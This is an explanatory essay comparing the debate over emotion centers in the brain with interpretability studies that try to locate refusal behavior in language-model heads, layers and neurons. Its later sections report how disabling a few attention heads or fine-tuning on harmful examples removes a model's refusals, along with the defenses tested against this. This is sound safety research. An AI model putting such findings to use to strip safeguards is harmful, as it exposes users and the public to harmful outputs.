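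Much of the evidence for this comes from outside the meta-analysis. Novel and unusual stimuli activate the amygdala even when they aren't frightening, and the response fades quickly with repetition. Animals with amygdala damage respond abnormally to new things. Rats can avoid a place where they met a threat, or kick bedding toward the threat, without relying on the amygdala. Stimulating the human amygdala produces many kinds of experience besides fear.

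Lindquist and colleagues can also explain fear conditioning in these terms. Once a tone has come before a shock, the tone matters to the animal, which turns its attention to it. A fear center wouldn't explain why the amygdala is also active when animals learn that a neutral signal predicts a reward. Lindquist and colleagues accept that circuits in the hypothalamus and elsewhere make animals freeze or attack, but regard them as circuits for actions. A frightened rat may freeze, flee or fight, using a different circuit for each. The researchers question what the word "fear" adds to the explanation if all of these count as fear circuits.

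Sander argues that appraisal theory explains the amygdala findings just as well. According to this theory, emotions arise when a person evaluates an event, for example as new, as pleasant, or as helping or blocking a goal. Sander and his colleagues proposed in 2003 that the amygdala detects whether something is relevant to a person's current goals, needs and values. Relevance in this sense sounds much like salience, but the two theories differ in the order of events. For Sander, the amygdala detects that the snake is relevant, and this detection causes the racing heart. In the conceptual act model, the amygdala helps to produce core affect, and the person then identifies what caused the feeling through conceptualization.

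Brain scans are poorly suited to settling which comes first, because the fMRI signal takes seconds to peak. Christian Waugh and James Schirillo also point out that the standard analysis fixes the timing of the response in advance and estimates only its height. Klaus Scherer, another appraisal theorist, adds that emotions in his model are also built from processes that aren't specific to emotion. The meta-analysis therefore counts against a fear center in the amygdala but doesn't favor constructionism over appraisal theory.

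### Is there a center for feeling good?

Even if fear and anger lack centers, the brain might have separate systems for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (2016), tested this with a much larger database of 397 studies, 914 contrasts and 6,827 participants. They compared three hypotheses about valence, the quality of being pleasant or unpleasant:

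- Under the bipolar hypothesis, one system tracks the whole scale. Its activity steadily rises, or steadily falls, as feelings go from bad through neutral to good.
- Under the bivalent hypothesis, there are two independent systems. Some regions become consistently active for good feelings but not bad ones, and others do the reverse.
- Under the hypothesis of an affective workspace, the same set of regions handles both, and the neurons in it form different combinations on different occasions.

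The team found little evidence for either of the first two. The results favored the workspace, which includes regions usually associated with emotion. So the team did not find dedicated systems even for a distinction that every known culture makes and that babies can feel when only a few days old.

The 2012 meta-analysis limits this conclusion to activity that fMRI can measure, with good reason. Recordings from monkeys have found some amygdala cells that fire more for juice and others that fire more for an unpleasant puff of air. Both kinds are spread throughout the structure, so a single voxel could easily contain both.

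Other animal experiments support the workspace at a finer scale. In the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, some cells respond equally to rewards and to unpleasant events. In rats, disrupting the chemical signal glutamate at one end of the nucleus accumbens makes the animals seek things out when they feel safe, but can make them defensive when their surroundings are threatening. In a worm with only 302 neurons, one smell-sensing neuron can direct the animal toward an odor or away from it, depending on which other chemicals are present in its nervous system. Specialized and flexible cells evidently coexist, and a pooled map can't show how many of each there are.

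Lindquist and colleagues also left out studies of reward, reasoning that wanting something is different from enjoying it. The distinction is defensible, but a system dedicated to positive feelings might show up most clearly in those studies, so the finding is less certain for rewards than for pleasant pictures or happy faces.

### A prediction that was easier to satisfy

Constructionism is harder to refute than locationism. It predicts only that many regions will be active for many emotions, whereas a single counterexample can refute a claim that a brain region is specific to one emotion. The 2012 article concedes this, calling constructionism "a hypothesis with more flexible empirical requirements". It tried to compensate by choosing studies that favored locationism. Hamann replied that the article hadn't shown this was enough. He added that if the data had revealed a center for fear, the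 model could probably have accommodated it as another part of core affect.

Shared activity is also weak evidence that emotions arise when core affect, memory, language and attention combine. That would require the regions responsible to exchange information, but Gopikrishna Deshpande and colleagues point out that two regions can be active in the same study without influencing each other. They recommend testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's later activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts.

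Another worry is that language and attention regions were active because of what volunteers had to do in the scanner, such as labeling faces or rating their feelings. Lindquist and colleagues answer that every contrast subtracted a neutral condition, so the extra activity must belong to the emotion. Subtraction removes activity that the task produces equally in both conditions, but a frightening picture could still cause fear, which then draws more attention and thought than a picture of a chair would. In that case, attention would be a consequence of the emotion rather than one of its ingredients.

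A later fMRI study tested the two theories more fairly by fixing eight predictions in advance to distinguish them. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* reports that the results favored construction. Brain responses to emotional events were mostly idiosyncratic, and what they had in common was shared across the emotion categories. This is better support for constructionism than the 2012 data, because the predictions could have failed.

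The two sides had not agreed on how to interpret a distributed network that served only one emotion. Lindquist and colleagues note that studies of the resting brain have found networks for functions such as memory and attention, but none that corresponds to fear or anger. They hadn't tested whether each emotion has its own combination of regions. If it does, and the regions are scattered across the brain instead of forming an inherited anatomical unit, they would count that as support for constructionism. Scarantino strongly disagrees. He argues that a network that produces only fear would make fear a real cause in the brain, however widely its parts were scattered. Researchers have since looked for such combinations, for example in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*.

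## The case that each emotion is a pattern spread across the brain

A combination of regions could identify fear even if each region is also active in other emotions. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* was an early statement of this view. It accepted that the brain probably has no anger module, but argued that anger could still have a neural signature in activity spread over many areas. Earlier researchers might have missed this signature because they were looking for single regions.

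Supporters of this view agree with locationists that brain activity should differ from one emotion to another, and with constructionists that no region belongs to a single emotion. Their evidence comes from pattern classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to tell emotions apart.

### How a pattern classifier learns

Suppose a scan gave only two numbers, the activity in region 1 and the activity in region 2. Three frightened volunteers produce the pairs (5, 4), (9, 8) and (2, 1). Three angry ones produce (4, 5), (8, 9) and (1, 2). Region 1 by itself is nearly useless for telling the emotions apart, because its values run from 2 to 9 in fear and from 1 to 8 in anger. But region 1 is more active than region 2 in every frightened volunteer and less active in every angry one. We can therefore classify all six people correctly by giving region 1 a weight of +1 and region 2 a weight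 of −1, adding the weighted values, and labeling a positive total as fear and a negative total as anger.

A real classifier does the same with hundreds of regions or thousands of voxels. It computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is the activity at one place, each w is the weight for that place, and b shifts the cutoff. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the scores separate the labeled scans as well as possible. The finished set of weights is a direction, in the same sense as in a neural network. One common method trains a separate classifier for each pair of emotions and lets them vote, so five emotions need ten classifiers.

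Success on the training scans proves very little. With far more voxels than scans, software can nearly always find weights that fit, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore hold back some of the data, train on the rest, and see how often the classifier labels the held-back scans correctly. They usually repeat this until each part of the data has been held back once. With five equally common emotions, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

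The meaning of a classifier's accuracy depends on which data the researchers held back for testing. In *Universal and culture-tuned neural codes for vocal emotion*, Koeda, Cagna and colleagues (2026) played emotional voices to 41 people in three runs. They trained a classifier on two runs and tested it on the third, which shows whether a pattern repeats within the same person. In a hearing area on the right side of the brain, accuracy was 31% for sad voices but 17% for angry ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. The average over all five categories was about 22%. The result for sadness may partly reflect a bias toward the label "sad", which would raise accuracy for sad voices and lower it for others.

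Holding out all of a person's data is a harder test, because the pattern has to work on someone new. Holding out entire studies is harder still, because the scanners, stimuli and laboratory methods also change.

### One model for 148 studies

*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) used the hardest of these tests. Wager and Barrett were on the team, as they had been for the 2012 meta-analysis. The team collected 377 maps from 148 studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness but, as in other meta-analyses, had only the peak coordinates.

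For each emotion, the model estimates a set of centers around which peaks tend to fall, from about 31 for happiness to 52 for anger. It also estimates how widely the reported peaks scatter around those centers. Given the peaks from a study it hasn't seen, it works out how likely each emotion would be to produce them, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(emotion | peaks) ∝ P(peaks | emotion) × P(emotion)

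The team treated all five emotions as equally likely beforehand, so the model's predictions depended only on the peaks. The model identified the right emotion 66% of the time on average, compared with 35% and 33% for two standard classifiers on the same task.

| Emotion | Maps of this emotion labeled correctly | Maps of other emotions given this label | Share of these labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
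| Fear | 86% | 20% | 63% |
| Disgust | 76% | 6% | 74% |
| Sadness | 65% | 6% | 67% |
| Happiness | 59% | 9% | 62% |
| Anger | 43% | 1% | 89% |

The scores for fear, which looks like the clearest pattern, and anger, which looks like the weakest, depend partly on how often the model assigned each label. The other columns show that it assigned "fear" often, even to a fifth of the maps of other emotions. It assigned "anger" rarely and was usually right when it did. A different threshold would have changed both scores, and the authors warn against concluding from them that anger is a more varied emotion than fear.

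The classifier could also have been distinguishing the experimental methods instead of the emotions. About 90% of the fear studies used visual images, compared with half of the sadness studies, and many of the other sadness studies asked people to recall sad events. The type of stimulus alone predicted the emotion with 32% accuracy, above chance but well below the model's 66%. Controlling for how the studies produced the emotion lowered the model's accuracy only to 61%. The differences in method that the team recorded therefore seem to explain only a small part of the result.

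The 66% measures how well the model can name the emotion a study tried to produce in a group of volunteers, which is easier than identifying one person's feelings.

Single regions added surprisingly little information about which emotion was present. The amygdala was likely to be active in all five emotions, and its stronger association with fear was mostly confined to one part, the basolateral complex. The information it carried about the emotion was also largely available from the cortex. None of the seven networks that earlier researchers had mapped in resting brains was enough to identify an emotion either. The emotions differed in their mix of activity across regions. In the cortex, the pattern for anger resembled the one for fear, while the pattern for disgust resembled those for happiness and sadness. Sadness stood out because activity in the cortex was largely unrelated to activity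 in the deeper structures.

The similarity between disgust and happiness fits poorly with the idea that the brain sorts feelings into good and bad. The model could separate the five categories, but the team's attempts to separate positive from negative emotions largely failed.

### From groups to individuals

Other researchers trained classifiers on the scans themselves. In *Discrete neural signatures of basic emotions* (2016), Nummenmaa and colleagues used short movies and mental imagery to produce six emotions in three experiments. A classifier trained on one method also worked on the other, so it probably hadn't just learned what the movies looked like. Classifiers trained on some people also worked on others. The areas that contributed most included several in the frontal lobes and along the midline toward the back of the brain, mostly outside the four supposed emotion centers.

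Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar trained classifiers for six emotions and a neutral state on brain scans of people who watched films or listened to instrumental music, and the classifiers also worked on new people. If the patterns reflect the emotions rather than the films and music, they should also appear without either. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* (Kragel, Knodt and colleagues, 2016) applied the classifiers to 499 young adults who lay in a scanner for about eight and a half minutes without a task. People who reported more depressed moods had more moments that were classified as sad, and more anxious people had more that were classified as fearful. Fear scores were highest at the beginning, when lying in a scanner is most unsettling, and then fell. Sadness scores fell even faster, which nervousness about the scanner explains less well.

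These effects were small. A person whose answers suggested a risk of depression had about 6% higher odds of a "sad" moment than someone with no symptoms. In a second experiment, 21 people reported their feelings at random times. The classifier matched the report 27.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% by chance. That supports a link between the patterns and people's feelings, but the classifier is too inaccurate to show how a particular person feels.

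Classifiers do far better when they only have to detect whether someone feels bad. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a pattern on 121 people who looked at unpleasant pictures and tested it on 61 others. The pattern distinguished strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy and emotion from physical pain with 92%. No single brain system was necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

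In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a similar pattern on scans of 59 people who watched unpleasant and neutral video clips. When used to compare two scans from the same person, it correctly identified the one from the unpleasant clips for all 33 people in a new group. It was also right for 94% of 358 people who had looked at still pictures, and for 82% of another 45. The pattern worked impressively well across different people and materials, but chance was 50%, and the tests didn't require distinguishing fear from disgust or anger.

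### Forty-six emotions at the movies

Five or six emotions are a small sample of what people feel. In *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025) scanned 50 women while they watched 39 scenes from Hollywood movies, almost two hours in all. Another 16 women rated the scenes every few seconds on 63 emotions, once for what the characters seemed to feel and once for what the women themselves felt. The rating took about 20 hours per person. The ratings were reliable for 46 of the emotions. Jealousy, shame and gratitude were among those hard to produce with a movie.

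The team used three of the five sets of scenes to learn how brain activity was related to the ratings, then tried to predict the ratings in the other two from activity in 273 regions. Their predictions were better than chance for 25 of the 46 felt emotions and 32 of the 46 perceived ones. The test scenes came from different clips, so the predictions couldn't rely on recognizing a particular scene. Adding measures of sound, movement and what was on the screen did not change the results in several areas that responded to many emotions.

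When the team grouped the emotions by the similarity of their brain responses, they found eight clusters, which they describe as eight main dimensions. That number is somewhat uncertain because some clusters were much less reliable than others. In the clusters around fear and amusement, more than 85% of the pairs of emotions had reliably similar responses across different sets of scenes, but in two other clusters fewer than 5% did. The ratings divided broadly into pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but the brain responses did not. For example, felt amusement was in the same cluster as felt confusion and perceived annoyance.

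Areas toward the back of the temporal lobe and along the midline responded to most emotions. Structures below the cortex were more selective, and some responded to only a few emotions. Anger and disgust were associated with activity changes in a limited set of regions, while fear and amusement involved large networks. These results give some support to locationism, which predicts that at least some regions will respond much more strongly to certain emotions than to others.

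But these preferences differed from what locationists had predicted. The amygdala responded mainly to amusement, joy and surprise seen in others, while the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, responded selectively to fear. Activity during fear, the emotion with the best-known supposed center, was among the most widespread. Saarimäki and colleagues warn that a selective response doesn't make a region responsible for one emotion. The scenes that activated the amygdala may have been more salient.

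The results for anger could also be explained by a weak emotional response. Viewers often saw anger in a character without feeling it themselves, and a weak response will reach statistical significance in fewer regions than a strong one. The ratings also changed slowly, so the analysis could easily have missed a brief reaction in the amygdala when something frightening appeared. The people in the scanner never rated the scenes, so the team had to assume they felt much the same as the raters.

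### Is a pattern a signature?

Constructionists accept that the classifiers work but dispute what the patterns are. In a paper with Clark-Polner and Johnson, Barrett argued that this kind of analysis doesn't provide evidence for basic emotions. In *Pattern Classification Explained*, Barrett (2017) explains the argument in plain language by imagining a phone app that has learned to sort photographs into healthful food and dessert. If the app is shown a doorknob, it still answers "food" or "dessert", because it can only compare the doorknob with its summaries of the two categories and pick the closer one.

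A summary also needn't match any real case. In the invented example above, the average of the three fear scans is about (5.3, 4.3), which no volunteer produced. The scan (9, 8) is far from that average, at a distance of 5.2, but a classifier that picks the nearer average will still correctly label it fear, because the anger average is 5.4 away. Barrett compares this to the average American family, which has 3.14 people. The number is useful, but no family has that size, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal size from which real families depart.

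Barrett could help build the Bayesian model without giving up constructionism because the model describes what instances of anger have in common on average, and two angry people may share very little of it. She and her co-authors think of each emotion as a population of varied instances. They compare it to the category "dwelling", which includes igloos and castles because people live in both, not because they share a design.

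The labels pose a further problem because researchers choose the categories in advance and then select films or stories that differ as much as possible between them. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* argues that a classifier's success under these conditions is poor evidence that the brain itself contains the categories. A classifier could probably learn to separate scans of people watching westerns from scans of people watching musicals, but few would conclude that the brain had evolved a circuit for either genre.

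Barrett also objects that different studies find different patterns for the same emotion. The evidence above gives her some support. The amygdala was associated more with fear in the Bayesian model, but more with amusement and joy in the movie study. Disgust looked much like happiness in one and had its own cluster in the other. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* found no patterns for basic emotions that held across faces, voices and bodies. Earlier studies that did find such patterns had asked volunteers to name the emotion, so the shared pattern may have come partly from the naming. The newer experiment tested emotions that people perceive in others, and its result may not hold for emotions they feel themselves.

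Defenders of the pattern view answer critics mainly by testing the patterns on new material. In Scientific American's *Can you tell someone’s emotional state from an MRI?* (2017), Barrett objected that nobody had clearly shown that a pattern from one study could recognize the same emotion in other people responding to a different stimulus. Jiang and colleagues have since shown this convincingly for negative emotion in general, but the case for particular emotions is weaker. Kragel and colleagues argue that their patterns must track more than the films and music used in training, because the patterns also follow people's moods at rest.

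Researchers can also partly address the doorknob problem by testing the pattern on things that resemble the emotion but aren't it. Chang and colleagues tested their pattern on pain, and it did not respond. But such tests can rule out only the alternatives that somebody has thought to try.

*Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* tested published brain patterns for emotions on data from three other studies. Most patterns for negative emotions were stronger when women looked at unpleasant pictures than at neutral ones, as expected, but the pattern for sadness was slightly weaker. The pictures may not have been sad, but they may not have matched the other emotions either. If the anger pattern responds to unpleasant pictures of all kinds, it may be measuring unpleasantness rather than anger.

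*Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (2026) tested an established pattern for negative feeling in 730 people. The pattern became stronger when they looked at unpleasant material. They then tried to feel better by thinking about the material differently, a technique called reappraisal. The pattern became slightly stronger again, when it should have weakened. It may also pick up attention or mental effort, both of which reappraisal requires.

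Calling these patterns "signatures" overstates what the experiments have shown. A signature of fear would have to be both consistent and specific, but a classifier can reach 100% accuracy with a pattern that is neither, as long as each scan is slightly closer to the summary pattern for the correct emotion than to those for the other emotions being compared. For the same reason, decoding an emotion from a scan is a form of reverse inference, however many voxels are used. The experiments do establish that brain activity contains information about which emotion a person is having, and that some of this information is shared across people.

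### What all three camps accept

The camps now disagree less than their labels suggest. Constructionists helped show that emotion categories have distinguishable patterns when researchers average over many studies. Defenders of basic emotions, such as Celeghin and colleagues, accept that one region can serve several emotions. Supporters of the pattern view have found regions that respond more to some emotions than to others, but don't claim that any region is dedicated to a single emotion.

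All three camps can also accept that brain scans don't rule out specialized cells. According to the Bayesian model paper, its data are too coarse to examine small groups of neurons, which is where the mouse experiments found some of the best evidence for specialization. But none of the camps would now conclude that a person is afraid just because a scan shows activity in the amygdala.

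## The case that safety-relevant concepts sit in particular heads, layers or neurons

Neuroscientists searched for emotion centers using voxels that each contain a million cells or more, whereas interpretability researchers can disable a single attention head in a language model and read what the model then writes. Several teams have reported that a few heads, a short run of layers or a small share of the neurons accounts for most of a model's refusals of harmful requests. Of the claims made about AI, these are the most similar to the idea that fear is located in the amygdala.

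### Why safety might have a location

Researchers who expect localization in networks can argue from training, much as locationists argue from evolution. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, point out that a model refuses very different requests in similar ways, and that networks can lose many parameters without much harm. Safety training could therefore succeed by relying on a few parts of the network, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping backups of those parts.

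Heads, layers and neurons are also divisions of the network itself, whereas a voxel's borders come from the scanner. Each attention head, for example, has its own weights and adds its own output to the residual stream, so one head can do a job that neighboring heads don't.

Some locations recur from model to model. Zhou and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, with Vicuna-7b, which another team trained from the same base model. The ten highest-scoring safety heads in the two models overlapped considerably, which would be unlikely if the scores were noise. But the shared base model makes this overlap weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

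Localization would also be useful to developers, who could monitor a known set of parts and protect those parts while customers retrain the model. This is a good reason to test localization claims, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

### Attention heads

Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. To rank them, Zhou and colleagues gave the model a harmful request, disabled one head and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed:

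score(head) = D(P with the head ‖ P without the head)

P is the set of probabilities for all possible next tokens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The intact model almost always begins to refuse, so a large change in these probabilities suggests that the altered model is more likely to answer.

Disabling the top-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 4% to 64%, and the share that Vicuna answered from 27% to 55%. One head makes up about 0.006% of the model's parameters. Because the top head could differ from one request to the next, the team also looked for heads that mattered across a whole set of requests. In Llama-2, disabling a single head chosen this way raised the share by 63 percentage points on one set and 58 on another. Disabling three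 heads raised it by 72 and 68 points. The effect shrank with larger groups of heads, partly because the model began to produce nonsense.

As a control, the team also disabled each of the 1,024 heads separately. Disabling most of them made almost no difference, and the same few stood out on both sets of requests. This is good evidence that those few heads matter across requests, though the model still failed to comply with about three in ten requests.

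To test whether the heads were specific to safety, Zhou and colleagues gave the altered model five standard tests of reading, reasoning and science knowledge. Its scores fell only a little, and they concluded that the heads are primarily responsible for safety. Tests like these can show that a head isn't essential to general ability, but not whether it also helps the model with other things, such as noticing sarcasm or following a developer's instructions about tone.

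The result also depends heavily on how the researchers disabled a head. Their main method left the head running but blurred its attention, so it could no longer pick out particular words. When they reduced the head's output almost to nothing, disabling the heads they had chosen for a whole set of requests raised the share of answered requests by at most three percentage points. If a safeguard sits in a head, removing nearly all of that head's output should remove the safeguard. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these heads extract information about harmful content, and that other parts of the model can make up for the loss of a head. But a blurred head may also feed misleading information to later layers, in which case that information causes some of the damage, rather than the loss of what the head normally does. The two methods also selected mostly different heads, so the comparison isn't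 exact.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of its base model, which had received no safety training, and the model stayed almost as safe as before. The heads had apparently learned their role in pre-training. They may detect harmful content, with other components then learning to respond to that signal with a refusal.

### Do a few heads carry too much?

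In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the concentration of safety in a few heads as a weakness. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. They scored each head by how much it writes along the refusal direction, which is the model's average activity on harmful prompts minus its average activity on harmless ones. Then they disabled the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers.

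Disabling a moderate number of heads made the models much more harmful. With 50 heads disabled, Llama-3 fluently answered requests it had refused before. That is about 5% of its heads, so "a few" means something different here than in Zhou and colleagues' work. The older Qwen model behaved differently. With 200 heads disabled, 46% of its answers were expressions of confusion, which probably reflect damage to the model more than a return of caution.

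In Llama-2, certain heads ranked near the top for all 50 prompts. They were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found the important heads mainly in early ones. Huang and colleagues note the disagreement. Different scoring methods could explain it. Zhou's score measures all the effects of disrupting a head, including those on later heads that depend on it, while Huang's measures only what the head itself writes along one direction. Early heads might detect a harmful request and later heads might write the refusal. If so, both teams are right about their own measure, and which heads count as Llama-2's safety heads depends on the measure used.

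Huang's score also ignores signs. A head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly toward it.

The team then tried to spread safety across more attention heads. They trained the models on refusals while randomly switching off half of the heads, so that the models couldn't depend on any particular few. Afterward, disabling the top heads made the models harmful much more gradually. The models also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. One kind of attack that had succeeded every time against all four original models now succeeded at most 4% of the time. The highest remaining success rate was 21%, for another attack on the newer Qwen model. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

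The experiment compared retrained models with the originals, so the extra safety training may account for part of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that training produces concentration and can undo it. A developer who finds where refusal is located in one version of a model can't assume that it will be in the same place in the next.

### Layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) places the ability to recognize malicious requests in a short block of middle layers. The study examined four models in two steps, first comparing each model's activity on pairs of questions. In the early layers, activity was about as similar for an ordinary question and a malicious one as for two ordinary questions. In the middle layers, a clear gap opened between the two kinds of pair. According to Baek's slides on the paper, the gap seems to come from safety training, since it wasn't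 a general property of the pre-trained models.

The researchers found the edges of the block using over-rejection, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They strengthened a block of layers and counted the refusals. Adding a layer that mattered for safety increased the count, while adding an irrelevant one weakened the effect. They then froze the resulting block during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The models kept far more of their safety than under full fine-tuning and learned their new tasks about as well.

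Other research partly agrees. *Panacea* (2025) also finds that the early and middle layers of Llama-2-7B contribute most to safety, and *Surgery* (2026) describes the results of several such methods as largely consistent. However, "early and middle" can cover more than half of a network. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) is more precise and reports that layer 13 of a Llama 3 model is safety-sensitive. Activity in that layer was also the most useful for identifying ordinary-looking training examples that weaken a model's refusals. But the search started at layer 11, so it couldn't have confirmed most of the published block for Llama 3, which runs from layer 6 to layer 12.

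Components described as "important for safety" can also have opposite effects. *SLDR* (2026), a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, distinguishes layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that reduce them.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to repeat both steps of the safety-layer study. In the first, the gap in the middle layers appeared with all ten sets of requests they used. In the second, they couldn't reproduce the over-rejection results, and three different sets of requests didn't lead them to one particular block. They used a different judge to count refusals, which they had built with GPT-4, and this may be part of the reason. But if the edges of the block depend on which judge is used, they are not very firm.

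The hardest test came in October 2026, when Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the published layers and fine-tuned the same four models on a hundred harmful examples (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, 2026). As a control, they froze an equal number of layers elsewhere. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused, as a range over three runs.

| Model | Published safety layers | Before the attack | Safety layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
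|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2b | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published layers protected refusal no better than freezing other layers. The original study claimed that its method preserves safety under fine-tuning, but the method fails against this attack.

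Lee and colleagues leave open the possibility that refusal has a location. In six other models, they copied activity at one layer from the healthy version into the damaged version while the damaged version wrote its answer. Refusals returned once the copied layer was deep enough, and the necessary depth was similar from run to run. Copying activity from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on what the activity contained.

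When the training data contained only a few harmful examples, freezing every layer up to that depth also preserved more refusals than the control did in all four models tested this way. With a hundred harmful examples the refusals disappeared, but an automated judge still rated the answers as less harmful than those of unprotected models. Freezing these layers could help a company worried about a few harmful examples in a customer's data, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

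They also found that a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in three base models that had received no safety training. The information was therefore available before the models learned to refuse, and the gap in the middle layers may mark where safety training makes that information affect the response.

The layer studies provide little evidence about whether these layers are specific to safety. A block of seven layers is more than a fifth of Llama 3, and everything the model does passes through it, so at most the layers are selective for safety. Freezing them without hurting performance on a new task also doesn't show that the task doesn't use them, because frozen layers still process inputs even though their weights don't change.

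### Neurons

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tests smaller candidates, called safety neurons, by running two versions of a model on the same prompt, one with safety training and one without. Before each token of the answer, the researchers copy the activity of selected neurons from the safety-trained version into the other, which then produces the token. If the answers become safer, those neurons carry at least part of what safety training added.

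The selected neurons are a small share of the model, but there are so many of them that they have a location only in the loose sense that a distributed brain network does. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, this method changed about 5% of the parameters, or more than 300 million numbers, and 64% of harmful requests succeeded afterward. With their own method, which changed three heads containing 0.018% of the parameters, 72% succeeded.

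A concept's neurons should also stay the same when researchers look for them with different examples. Li and colleagues tested this with ten sets of harmful requests. One of their methods defines a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, including those in the attention step, and selects the ones whose removal changes the model's activity most on every harmful request. They ran it once per set and computed

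overlap = parts selected all ten times / parts selected at least once

The overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models. Perfect agreement would give 1, but the measure is strict. Suppose ten searches each select 100 neurons, with 90 common to all ten searches and the other ten unique to each. Together they select 190 different neurons, so the overlap is 90/190, or 0.47, even though any two searches share 90% of their neurons. The result is therefore compatible with a large stable core.

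Li and colleagues then removed the neurons that the same method also selected for ordinary, harmless requests, and the overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.19. This result is more damaging because it means the neurons that appeared in every search were disproportionately ones that the model also uses for ordinary requests. In the terms used for brain regions, the more specific neurons tended to be less consistent. The same drop occurred in two other kinds of search, which select individual weights or the changes made by fine-tuning.

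The overlap also depended on the choice of examples. In Llama 3, nine of the ten sets came from one source. Adding the ninth of these lowered the overlap by only 3%, but then adding the tenth set, from another source, lowered it by 24%. Someone who draws every test set from one collection could easily mistake what those examples have in common for a fixed location in the model. Li and colleagues leave open whether no stable region exists or current methods can't find it.

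A single neuron can also appear important because disturbing almost any neuron shifts the output a little. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) guards against this in a study of ten models that handle both images and text. The researchers screen candidate neurons with a probe, then replace each one's activity with its average and measure how far the probability of refusing falls. They do the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions, and correct for the number of tests. They also repeat the search to look for neurons that take over when others fail. A neuron that passes does affect refusal, but it could still have other functions.

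### Ekman's six emotions in a language model

The most direct parallel to the search for emotion centers is *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a language model that produce anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They took this list of emotions from Paul Ekman. They mainly studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generate 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, such as a manager praising a report, taking note of it or sending it back. They told the Llama model to reply to each event in each of the six emotions and recorded its activity. Subtracting the average over the six replies removed most of the event's own effect and left a direction for each emotion. By layer 12, the directions for anger and disgust were close together, as were those for sadness and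 fear. The emotions were grouped differently in the human brain data, with anger close to fear in the cortex.

They then ranked neurons by how much each one pushed the activity along an emotion's direction, and heads by how much that activity fell when they silenced the head. On new events, silencing the top two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened the emotion's signal, and silencing more, up to 128, added little. Silencing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect in ten repetitions. Heads showed the same pattern.

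For neurons, the comparison with the random control is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking measures how much a neuron adds along the direction, and the test measures how much is left along that direction after silencing it. Silencing a high-ranking neuron therefore lowers the result at that layer almost by definition.

A test on the model's writing avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit for each emotion, with an average of ten neurons or heads for each of the model's 56 attention and feed-forward steps. They then added the emotion's typical activity to those parts, without prompting the model to express any emotion. GPT-4o-mini rated the tone as matching the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 98.96% when the prompt asked for the emotion and 91.22% when the team steered along the emotion's direction. The team checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings by hand.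 Surprise improved most, from 68% with steering to 100% with the circuit.

These circuits look more specific than anything in the pooled brain scans. On average, the overlap between two emotions was only 0.056 for neurons, compared with 0.454 for heads. The team concluded that each emotion has its own neurons but shares attention pathways with the others. The difference is partly because the model has far fewer heads than neurons. Each layer has only 24 heads, so two random selections of ten would share about four, whereas two random selections of ten from its more than 8,000 feed-forward neurons would almost never share one. The neuron overlap is low but still far above chance.

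The comparison also included only emotions. A neuron in the anger circuit might respond to legal threats, rude customers or exclamation marks, and comparing the anger and sadness circuits wouldn't show this. The experiment doesn't establish that the six categories are natural units of the model either, since the team chose them in advance, just as the researchers who trained the brain classifiers chose theirs.

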